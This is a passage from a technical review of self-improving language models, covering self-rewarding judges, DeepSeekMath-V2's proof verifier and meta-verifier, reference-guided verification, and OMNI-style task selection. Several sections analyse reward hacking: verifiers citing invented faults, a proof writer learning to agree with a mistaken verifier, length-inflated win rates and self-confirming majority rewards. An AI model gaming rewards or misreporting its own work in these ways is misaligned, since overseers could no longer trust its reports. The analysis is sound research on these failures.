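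The gains were smaller on direct comparisons with human opinion. Agreement with people's choices on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 ratings rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### Two reward signals in one model

A self-rewarding model contains a second, hidden judge. DPO works by making preferred answers more likely than they were in a reference model, so the change in an answer's probability can itself serve as a score:

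$$\text{score}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)\big] + c$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to answer $y$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The term $c$ depends only on the request, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same request. If training has tripled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer D, A has a higher implied score than D.

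*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated Yuan's procedure with the small model Mistral-7B and found that this implied score disagreed with the verdicts the model wrote as a judge on about half of the pairs, roughly what chance would give. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on. Either the earlier verdicts were bad and the model had learned from them, or the judge had not improved as hoped. Both explanations are plausible, since the model's written verdicts were right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench.

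Zhou and colleagues also showed how much answer length can distort win rates. With an instruction-trained version of Mistral, three rounds of self-rewarding raised the plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-adjusted rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%. The answers nearly doubled in length, which accounted for most of the apparent progress.

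Their remedy penalises the model when its two signals disagree, and uses only pairs where they agree to train its answers. It also corrects directly for length. With these changes, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% in three rounds. On RewardBench, the chosen winner was also more likely to be right when the signals agreed, so agreement is a useful filter. But both signals come from the same model, so this filter can't catch errors they share.

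### How long the improvement lasts

None of these experiments ran for more than five rounds, and the gains tended to shrink. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the first round added 8.5 points and the last two added 0.8 combined. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops that train a model on its own outputs that pass a check. A better model produces more outputs that pass, which gives the next round more to learn from. The paper shows that this feedback can sustain improvement and explains why the improvement eventually levels off, presumably because there is little left to add once almost every output passes.

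A more hopeful result comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, who prove that the influence of a poor starting model can fade exponentially over the rounds. Their proof follows a quantity $\kappa$, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

$\kappa$ is 4 if the model gives its favourite answer $y^*$ a probability of one quarter on every request, and 1 if it always gives $y^*$ a probability of 1. The rounds lower $\kappa$, so the model's probability becomes more concentrated on $y^*$. But the reward in this proof is the probability that the model already gives to an answer, so $\kappa$ can be 1 even when the answers are wrong. The theorem explains how the loop becomes consistent with itself, but not whether it moves towards what people would prefer.

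Longer experiments suggest that a model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems without the answer key, rewarding it for confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. With the majority-vote reward, the model at first did as well as one trained with the key, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps, roughly four passes through the problems, but did not prevent it. In a closer look at 25 individual problems, training changed whether the model's main answer was right in only three cases. In the rest, it made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

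He and colleagues deliberately exclude judges like Yuan's, which read an answer and reason about its quality, so the figure of 1,000 steps doesn't apply to such judges. A judge of this kind might stay useful for longer because it can notice faults that a vote would miss. But scores drifted and gains shrank in the shorter experiments, which give no strong reason to expect this. A survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), also reports work in which the gains from self-generated supervision level off below what external labels achieve.

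Training loops last longer when the reward comes from outside the model being trained. In *Co-RL* (2026), two models from different families, Qwen and Llama, supply each other's rewards on mathematics problems. Training stayed stable, and both models finished about 22 percentage points ahead of versions trained on their own majority votes. He and colleagues see more promise in checks that do not depend on any model's opinion, such as running a program, because a compiler is equally reliable whether the programmer is strong or weak. The software agent could use such a check for its database moves, but for its guide for new engineers it could at best use a second model's opinion.

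### What "no human labels" leaves out

Several of these papers describe self-improvement without human supervision, which is true only in the narrow sense that nobody labelled new preferences while the loop ran. *Self-Taught Evaluators* and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both start from instruction-trained versions of Llama 3, whose makers had already used human feedback to shape what the models treat as a good answer. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a capable starting model that is already reasonably aligned to human preferences. It also relies on requests from real users and on a second instruction-trained model that wrote the answer pairs.

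Human labels can also enter through design choices. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer for image descriptions without human preference labels. It learned to rate a caption from the web above a copy with one fact changed, such as the colour of a fence. But the scorer uses the internal activity of an instruction-trained model as its input, and the researchers used a human-labelled test to choose which layer to take it from. On one version of the model, using the chosen layer instead of the last one raised the result by 5.8 points.

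By this standard, Yuan's experiment has the cleaner start, because Llama 2 70B had not been fine-tuned before the seed. It also best shows what a small seed can do. When Yuan and colleagues left out the 1,630 judging examples, the model often failed to give a usable score and otherwise tended to give everything a 4. The loop then produced 541 and 429 training pairs in its two rounds, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 when the examples were included, and the answers improved much less. The same examples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's agreement with humans by only 0.4 points. The two models differ in size and in other ways, but one likely reason for the small gain is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned much of what the examples cover.

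This makes it hard to tell from such experiments how many seed labels a handover needs. Counting only the judging examples leaves out the far larger body of preferences already in the starting model, which concern what people in general like in an answer. The software agent would inherit a fair sense of whether its guide is clear and polite, but the company's engineers would still have to teach it to judge whether the guide describes a safe way to move the company's data.

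## DeepSeekMath-V2: from expert-scored proofs to automatic labels

Engineers could teach the software agent to recognise a safe migration plan by scoring some of its plans, but they wouldn't want to keep doing so forever. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with mathematical proofs. Mathematicians scored a model's proofs, and their scores trained a verifier. The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs and grade them. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced all the human labelling.

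The researchers, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, could not rely on an answer key as STaR had, because many proof problems have no final answer. A program can check a proof with certainty if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose. Models trained on final answers often accepted prose proofs with obvious flaws. These models lacked the generation-verification gap that a model needs to learn from its own verdicts, so Shao and colleagues set out to create that gap with expert labels.

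### Scores from mathematicians

The 17,503 problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. A general DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of mistakes, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound argument with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap. A proof that cited a published result without proving it couldn't get a 1.

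These scores are the seed labels. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs the mathematicians scored, so readers can't use the experiment to estimate how many seed labels the method needs.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults it finds and ends with a score. Reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to the mathematicians' score:

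$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the verifier's. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0, a verifier that scores it 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores it 1 gets no reward. An analysis in the wrong format also gets no reward.

### Right scores with invented faults

This reward does not depend on the analysis. Suppose a proof fails because step 2 divides by a number that could be zero. The verifier could report a nonexistent error in step 5, give the proof a 0 and receive the full reward. A model using this analysis to repair the proof would rewrite a correct step and leave the faulty division unchanged.

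The remedy is meta-verification, a check on the analysis itself. Mathematicians rated the first verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, a model that rates analyses, and then trained the verifier further with a new reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

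$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented faults now receives no reward. The verifier also trained on the mathematicians' ratings, so one model learned both verification and meta-verification.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. The verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the training raised the ratings it was meant to raise, but we don't know whether mathematicians would have rated the new analyses as highly.

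The meta-verifier's instructions also limit it to assessing the faults that an analysis reports, so an analysis that misses an obvious error and reports no faults still passes. Only the score reward discourages missed errors. A verifier could therefore raise its ratings by omitting faults it wasn't sure of. The steady accuracy of the verifier's scores suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale, although average accuracy could stay the same if fewer false alarms offset more missed errors.

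*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for rewarding a verifier's reasons as well as its verdict. It compares two verifiers trained on university-level proofs that experts had annotated, one rewarded for verdicts alone and the other for verdicts and reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier rewarded for both rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about as many valid ones. The difference is only a few proofs. The meta-verifier's task was also easier than in DeepSeek's work, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's account of the same proof.

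Models often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues tested eleven configurations of leading models, first counting every rejection of an invalid proof and then only those whose reasons matched the experts'. The average rejection rate was 12.3 percentage points lower on the second count. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but rejected only 55.1% for adequate reasons.

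### A proof writer that grades itself

The verifier's score for a proof can serve directly as the reward for writing it. Shao and colleagues also wanted the writer to assess its own work, which it did badly at first. When they asked it for a proof and an assessment in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

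$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, which is also the $s$ in the second term, and $s'$ is now the grade the writer gives itself. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the writer's self-analysis. (A response in the wrong format again earns nothing.)

For example, a proof with minor errors, which the verifier scores 0.5, adds 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 to the reward. If the writer also scores its proof 0.5 and identifies the real errors, it gets the full 0.24 for self-assessment, for a total of 0.62. If it scores the proof as perfect, its score is off by 0.5, so it gets at most 0.12 for self-assessment and 0.50 in total. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case.

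| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer grades it accurately | Writer claims it is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 |

Accurate grading always raises the reward, but a better proof raises it more. A flawed proof with an inflated grade receives a higher reward (0.50) than a worthless proof with an accurate grade (0.24). The reward therefore doesn't favour deliberately bad proofs, as a reward for calibration alone would.

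To earn the 0.24 for admitting failure, the writer must also find the actual flaw. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of proving a very hard theorem and couldn't locate the mistake in a failed attempt. Claiming success earns $p$ on average, whereas submitting an incomplete argument and naming the gap earns 0.24. If $p$ is below 0.24, the writer does better to admit that it is stuck, which is sensible if someone is going to rely on the proof.

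Above that level, the grade is a poor measure of the writer's doubt. If the writer thinks a proof is 60% likely to be correct and otherwise worthless, a grade of 1 earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, 0.5 earns 50%, and 0 earns at most 40%, so the writer should claim a perfect proof. Under the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used, the best choice would have been to state a confidence of 60%.

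A more serious problem arises when the verifier is wrong. If it gives a full score to a proof with a hidden flaw that the writer has noticed, the writer earns 0.76 for admitting the flaw and grading the proof 0, but 1 for claiming the proof is perfect. The writer therefore learns to agree with the verifier, which is honest only when the verifier is right.

### Automatic labels

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and the mathematicians needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier produce several analyses of each proof, so that the annotators could examine suspected faults instead of searching from scratch. Since the meta-verifier also examines suspected faults, the model could do this step automatically.

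1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes $m$ meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. The program finds the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least $k$ valid analyses gave that score, it becomes the label.
4. If the checks confirm no fault in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
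5. In all other cases, the program discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Shao and colleagues don't give the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$. Suppose a proof gets 8 analyses, each analysis gets 5 checks, and the threshold is 2. Five analyses find no fault in the proof, one gives it 0.5 for a missing detail, and two give it 0 for dividing by a number that could be zero. If at least three of the five checks confirm each complaint about the division, the label is 0. If the checks confirm only one of those two complaints, the proof remains unresolved. If they reject all three complaints, the label is 1.

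Repetition helps because one analysis may miss a flaw that another catches. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw, 16 independent ones have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Kong and colleagues used a similar rule, under which a proof passes only if eight separate analyses accept it. With this rule, the share of invalid proofs their verifier rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

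But the calculation assumes that the analyses fail independently, and they can all share a mistake, as the repeated scores in Yuan's loop can. If every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label. The meta-verification checks examine only the faults that an analysis has reported, so the procedure is better protected against false alarms than against missed errors.

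In each round of training, Shao and colleagues improved the verifier first and then used it to train the writer, which started as a copy of the verifier. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The automatic procedure replaced human annotation in the last two rounds. But people had chosen the problems, written the scoring rules and set the thresholds, and the mathematicians' earlier labels still influenced the verdicts because the models had been trained on them.

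Little published evidence supports this switch from expert to automatic labels. Shao and colleagues say only that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and experts, without giving an agreement rate or the number of proofs checked. They also report results only for the final model, so it isn't clear how much the last two rounds added, or whether fresh expert labels would have added more.

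### The results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final model ran a long search in which it wrote and checked proofs. It began with 64 attempted proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote revised versions. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The table lists the results and the source of the grades.

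| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3% of points) | Experts for DeepSeek |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part credit on another (73.8%) | Experts for DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts for DeepSeek |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic and 30 advanced problems | 99.0% and 61.9% | Experts for DeepSeek |
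| 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, no revision | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs | DeepSeek's verifier |

The expert grades are good evidence that the model could write correct proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports broadly consistent scores after regrading the model's IMO-ProofBench answers, with 99.5% on the basic problems and 57.7% on the advanced ones.

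The graphs based on DeepSeek's verifier deserve less weight. The model was trained to satisfy a similar verifier and its rivals were not, so part of its lead may come from fitting the verifier's standards. On the shortlist problems, the proofs that the writer itself graded highest scored well above its average. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence of accurate self-assessment, but training had rewarded the writer for predicting the verifier's scores.

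The competition problems give a more independent test of self-evaluation. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the problems it didn't solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its attempts. Shao and colleagues don't report how often it did so, and the competitions had only 24 problems in total.

### Reference solutions instead of expert ratings

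Rating a verifier's analyses takes a mathematician's time. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) replaced these ratings with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in an attempt on its own often can when it also sees a correct solution. Similarly, the software agent might not see why its migration plan fails until it compares the plan with an engineer's successful one.

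In their method, one model plays two parts. As the teacher $V^*$, it sees a problem $x$, a solution attempt $y$ and a reference solution $y^*$. As the student $V_\theta$, it sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training brings the probabilities it gives to possible next words closer to the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^*(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

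$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the student for verdicts that match the answer key. After training, the student works without reference solutions. It had to be trained on its own writing, because fine-tuning it on the teacher's feedback brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student fine-tuned that way performs poorly once its wording departs from the teacher's.

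They tested the method with the small model Qwen3-8B on mathematics and science problems that it solved rarely (less than 20% of the time) or never in 32 attempts. The verifier gave feedback and the model revised its solution, for up to 20 rounds in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of final solutions with the right answer.

| Model and verifier | Mathematics, rarely solved | Mathematics, never solved | Science, rarely solved | Science, never solved |
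|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier | 27.4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, four times larger, without a verifier | 17.8 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 8.9 |

With an untrained verifier, Qwen3-8B scored 20.6% on the rarely solved mathematics problems and 11.4% on the science ones. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising each round, but accuracy did not change. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

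Wu and Raghunathan also tried a meta-verifier and found that it had little effect. This is weak evidence against DeepSeek's approach, because they didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and instead used GPT-5.2, without training it on mathematicians' ratings of analyses.

Wu and Raghunathan counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so their method would accept the faulty reasoning that DeepSeek's verifier is meant to catch. It also needs problems with known solutions. Textbooks and contest archives contain plenty of these, but an agent that has moved on to unsolved problems has no known solutions to check against.

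In a further experiment, they took the solver, which had stopped improving with the usual training, and trained it with the verifier's feedback between attempts. Its first-attempt success on the rarely solved problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, although it received no feedback before that attempt. Most of the gain didn't depend on the trained verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier's feedback and to 29.8% with the solver's own. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when success was 43.3% with its feedback and 39.4% with the solver's own.

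The answer key determined the reward throughout this experiment, and the verifier only gave advice. Bad advice could waste an attempt, but it couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, whereas a mistaken score from DeepSeek's verifier could.

### Later systems built on the method

An exact replication would be difficult. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the reward functions, and that the method needs human judgement at several stages. They built a much smaller prover by fine-tuning on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it picked up that model's way of writing proofs. In the reinforcement learning that followed, however, its grades came from a small, general-purpose open model, which used a detailed marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The prover scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench,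 and 57% when it could revise its work at length.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) followed the design more closely with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A newer DeepSeek model produced their examples of proving, verifying and meta-verifying, so they used no new expert scores for training. In reinforcement learning, they kept DeepSeek's reward for the proof but set the weight on self-analysis to zero instead of 0.24. They didn't compare the two versions, so whether rewarding self-analysis helps remains untested.

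Their system entered the 2026 olympiad, where the official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, and after the contest a jury of three models from other companies also gave it about 32. Both the verifier and the jury gave too much credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot of model-based verification. The two-point error was small, but adding more model judges would not have removed it.

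They also measured how the panel's errors changed with the number of favourable judgements required, using 300 proofs from their practice problems and the jury's verdicts as the standard. When all 16 judgements had to be favourable, the panel accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When 12 were enough, it accepted 25.4% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 30.9% of the correct ones. Even under the strict rule, the panel accepted a proof that relied on a false symmetry and reached a wrong result. Three versions of Nemotron had each given this proof eight perfect scores.

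A search can tolerate rejecting correct proofs because it can revise them and try again, but a labelling procedure that rejected them would distort the training data. Kong and colleagues encountered this problem when they added hard examples that experts had mostly marked as invalid. Their verifier then rejected more invalid proofs, but its acceptance of valid ones fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They restored the balance with about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. DeepSeek's procedure could introduce a similar bias when it discards unresolved proofs, and Shao and colleagues don't report how many it discarded.

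### Proof writing and proof checking in late 2026

The best systems now solve every problem at the olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect result in July 2026, a year after Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), official graders gave full marks to systems from RedNote and Huawei, and AI agents gave full marks to four other models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 also completed the contest in separate tests, with three past olympiad medallists reviewing the grades.

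Models have also proved new results in research mathematics. *QED* (2026) describes a system that worked on 18 research projects. Its verifier, based on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is encouraging, but with only 17 acceptances, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. The agreement also doesn't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

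Grading appears to lag behind. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had 20 models grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other, and no model agreed with the human grades that well. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. It nearly always rejected the valid proofs because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error. Newer models may do better.

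Expert labels are also inconsistent. The two experts gave the same grade to only 58% of the solutions, although their grades were within one point on 85%. Some of the difference between a verifier's scores and its seed labels therefore reflects disagreement among people.

Translating a proof into Lean allows a firmer check. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a proof correct when its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. The compiler checks that the formal proof is valid, so the model only has to judge whether the two versions match. The software agent can check a migration plan in a similar way, by running it on a copy of the database and comparing the records before and after.

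## OMNI: choosing tasks by a model of what people find interesting

To decide whether to spend tonight practicing migrations, the software agent needs more than a reliable judge of migration plans. It also needs an estimate of how much practice would help and some sense of which abilities are worth having. OMNI, a method from 2023, bases the estimate on the agent's own record. It uses a language model to judge which abilities are worth having, on the theory that the model's training text includes many people's statements about what they find worthwhile or dull.

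### Learning progress

Some self-play systems choose tasks by difficulty alone and prefer those with a middling success rate. That rule has an obvious trap. If a job fails half the time because the network drops connections at random, it looks like ideal practice, but practice will never improve it. Learning progress avoids the trap by measuring how fast the success rate is changing. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for a goal $g$ as the gain in the agent's chance of success, $P(g)$, over the next $k$ practice attempts:

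$$LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

The agent can't observe its future success rate, so most systems instead use the gain over the last $k$ attempts, $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$. Many also take the absolute value, so tasks the agent is forgetting get more practice too.

Suppose that the software agent's success rates develop like this over six weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
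|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database moves, success (%) | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 82 |
| Change from the week before | – | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Slow searches, success (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Change from the week before | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

If the agent divides its practice in proportion to the latest change, database moves get all of it after week 3, 56% after week 5 and 12% after week 6. The agent can discover for itself that slow searches have become learnable, as long as it still occasionally tries one at random.

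This rule is weak because it treats all progress alike. Once the agent can move a database with ten tables, it can learn to move one with eleven, then twelve, and it may make real progress on each variant for a while. It could spend years on such variants without learning anything a user would call a new skill.

### Adding a judge of interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) still uses learning progress to choose tasks, but adds a filter for interesting ones. The learner in its experiments is a small neural network that plays a game and receives a reward when it completes a given task. A separate language model, GPT-3 or GPT-4, classifies tasks as interesting or not. This model does not play the game or learn from the results.

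The first part of the method computes learning progress from regular tests of the learner. It subtracts the success that random actions would achieve, then compares a fast-moving average of the success rate, $p_{\text{recent}}$, with a slower one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$:

$$LP = |f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1}$$

The function $f$ magnifies differences between low success rates. The difference between 10% and 20% becomes 0.19, while the difference between 80% and 90% becomes only 0.015, so the learner concentrates on tasks it has just begun to succeed at.

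The second part sorts the tasks into interesting and boring.

1. A program takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and marks it as interesting.
2. The language model reads the list of interesting tasks, presented as things the learner already does well, and picks out the remaining tasks that are boring by comparison.
3. The two steps repeat until every task has a label.
4. The program multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001.

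In a game about gathering materials, "collect wood" might come first. The model then marks "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring, which leaves more practice for a different skill, such as "place table". A boring task gets a thousandth of the practice that an interesting task with the same learning progress gets.

### What the filter achieved

The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and mixed them with 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 tasks the learner always failed. The second environment, BabyAI, is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, such as going to an object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, has no fixed task list, so GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the conditions for checking them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs. A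 task counted as learned when the success rate reached 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting and boring (of 105) | Crafter, interesting only (of 15) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

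In Crafter, OMNI's learner mastered more of the repeat tasks than the one guided by learning progress alone, even though OMNI's filter held those tasks back. This is probably because advanced tasks require doing basic ones several times, so making an iron pickaxe also gives practice in collecting wood and stone.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The comparison systems drew on randomly generated tasks with up to ten stages, most of them far too hard. GPT-4 was prompted to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so its advantage could come largely from proposing easier ones.

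In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI also performed almost as well as an "oracle" that used interest labels the researchers wrote themselves. They take this as evidence that the language model captures much of what people find interesting. But in the main Crafter test, the "boring" tasks were mostly repeats of other tasks with a different number. A much simpler program, which grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions, did as well as GPT-3 on these repeats. GPT-3 did better once the boring tasks included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", which sound new but add little for a learner that can already do both parts. These results show that the model can recognise redundant tasks, which is only part of judging what is worth learning.

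### A mistake about the learner

In another Crafter experiment, the task list contained synonyms, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people would. But the learner received each task as a set of words and had no prior knowledge of English, so it had to discover separately what "gather" and "collect" required.

With this mistake, OMNI learned only 307 tasks, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 using the oracle's labels. Zhang and colleagues found the cause by comparing OMNI's labels with the oracle's. They then added to the prompt that the learner did not understand language and treated synonyms as completely different tasks. After this change, OMNI learned 393 tasks.

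The researchers fixed the problem easily once they understood it, but finding it required a set of correct labels, which they say would often be impractical to write in more complex settings. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their answers when given a table of the learner's success rates. This suggests that a model could sometimes correct such a mistake itself, though the researchers didn't build this into the training loop.

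### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from choosing tasks to building them. The learner is a simulated robot, modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, that can drive, turn and jump. An archive of earlier tasks starts with three descriptions written by people and grows as follows.

1. Claude 3 Opus reads up to ten similar tasks from the archive, five that a robot learned and five that it failed, and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
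2. The model writes a program that creates the simulated world and the reward. If the program doesn't run, it gets several chances to fix the errors.
3. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a robot on the task, starting from the skills of a robot that mastered a similar one.
5. A separate piece of generated code tests whether the robot has succeeded. The task joins the archive as learned, or, if it remains unsolved after a revision, as failed.

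The second interest check exists because the model that generates a task is given only a small part of the archive. The check also relies on the generation-verification gap, since it is often easier to recognise that an idea is stale than to come up with a new one.

In one run with training, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected one. When the researchers hid the record of failures from the task generator, it kept proposing tasks much like the failed ones, and robots learned only seven. When they removed the request for learnable tasks from the prompt, robots learned none. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing that request, because the replacement prompt also included a request for rich environments with many different objects, which probably made the tasks harder.

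A longer run of 200 rounds shows how varied the generated tasks can be, but no robot trained on them. The program assumed success at every task. One task was to pick up bricks, metal and wood on a building site and sort them into bins, although the robot cannot grip anything. Without real results, a generator guided only by interest can propose tasks that the learner cannot do.

The success tests were also imperfect. Faldor and colleagues showed videos of the robots to 50 people, and their judgments of whether the robot had succeeded matched the test's result in 72.7% of cases. The published code suggests one source of error. In one task, the robot must climb onto a box and jump on top of a wall, but the test passes as soon as the robot touches any part of the wall. An error like this puts a skill in the archive that the robot doesn't have, and later tasks may build on it.

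This study with people did not cover the interest judgements. To measure progress, the researchers counted tasks that were new, solved and interesting, but a language model again decided what was interesting. By that measure, OMNI-EPIC kept making progress for as long as they ran it. Its tasks were also more varied than those of a version without the interest prompts, based on a comparison of the tasks' text and code. Neither result shows whether people would have chosen the same tasks.

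### MAGELLAN: learning to predict progress

Learning progress is hard to measure across tens of thousands of goals. Testing the agent on each one takes too long. If the agent instead updates its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, most estimates will be out of date. People can group the goals and track progress on each group, but they have to know in advance which goals belong together.

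MAGELLAN trains the agent to make the estimates itself. After each attempt, the program stores the goal and whether the agent achieved it. A copy of the agent's language model, with a small added component, learns from recent attempts to predict the probability of success from the description of the goal. This resembles the training of P(IK), except that the labels keep arriving as the agent changes. The program also saves older versions of the predictor, so it can estimate learning progress from two predictions:

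$$\widehat{LP}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

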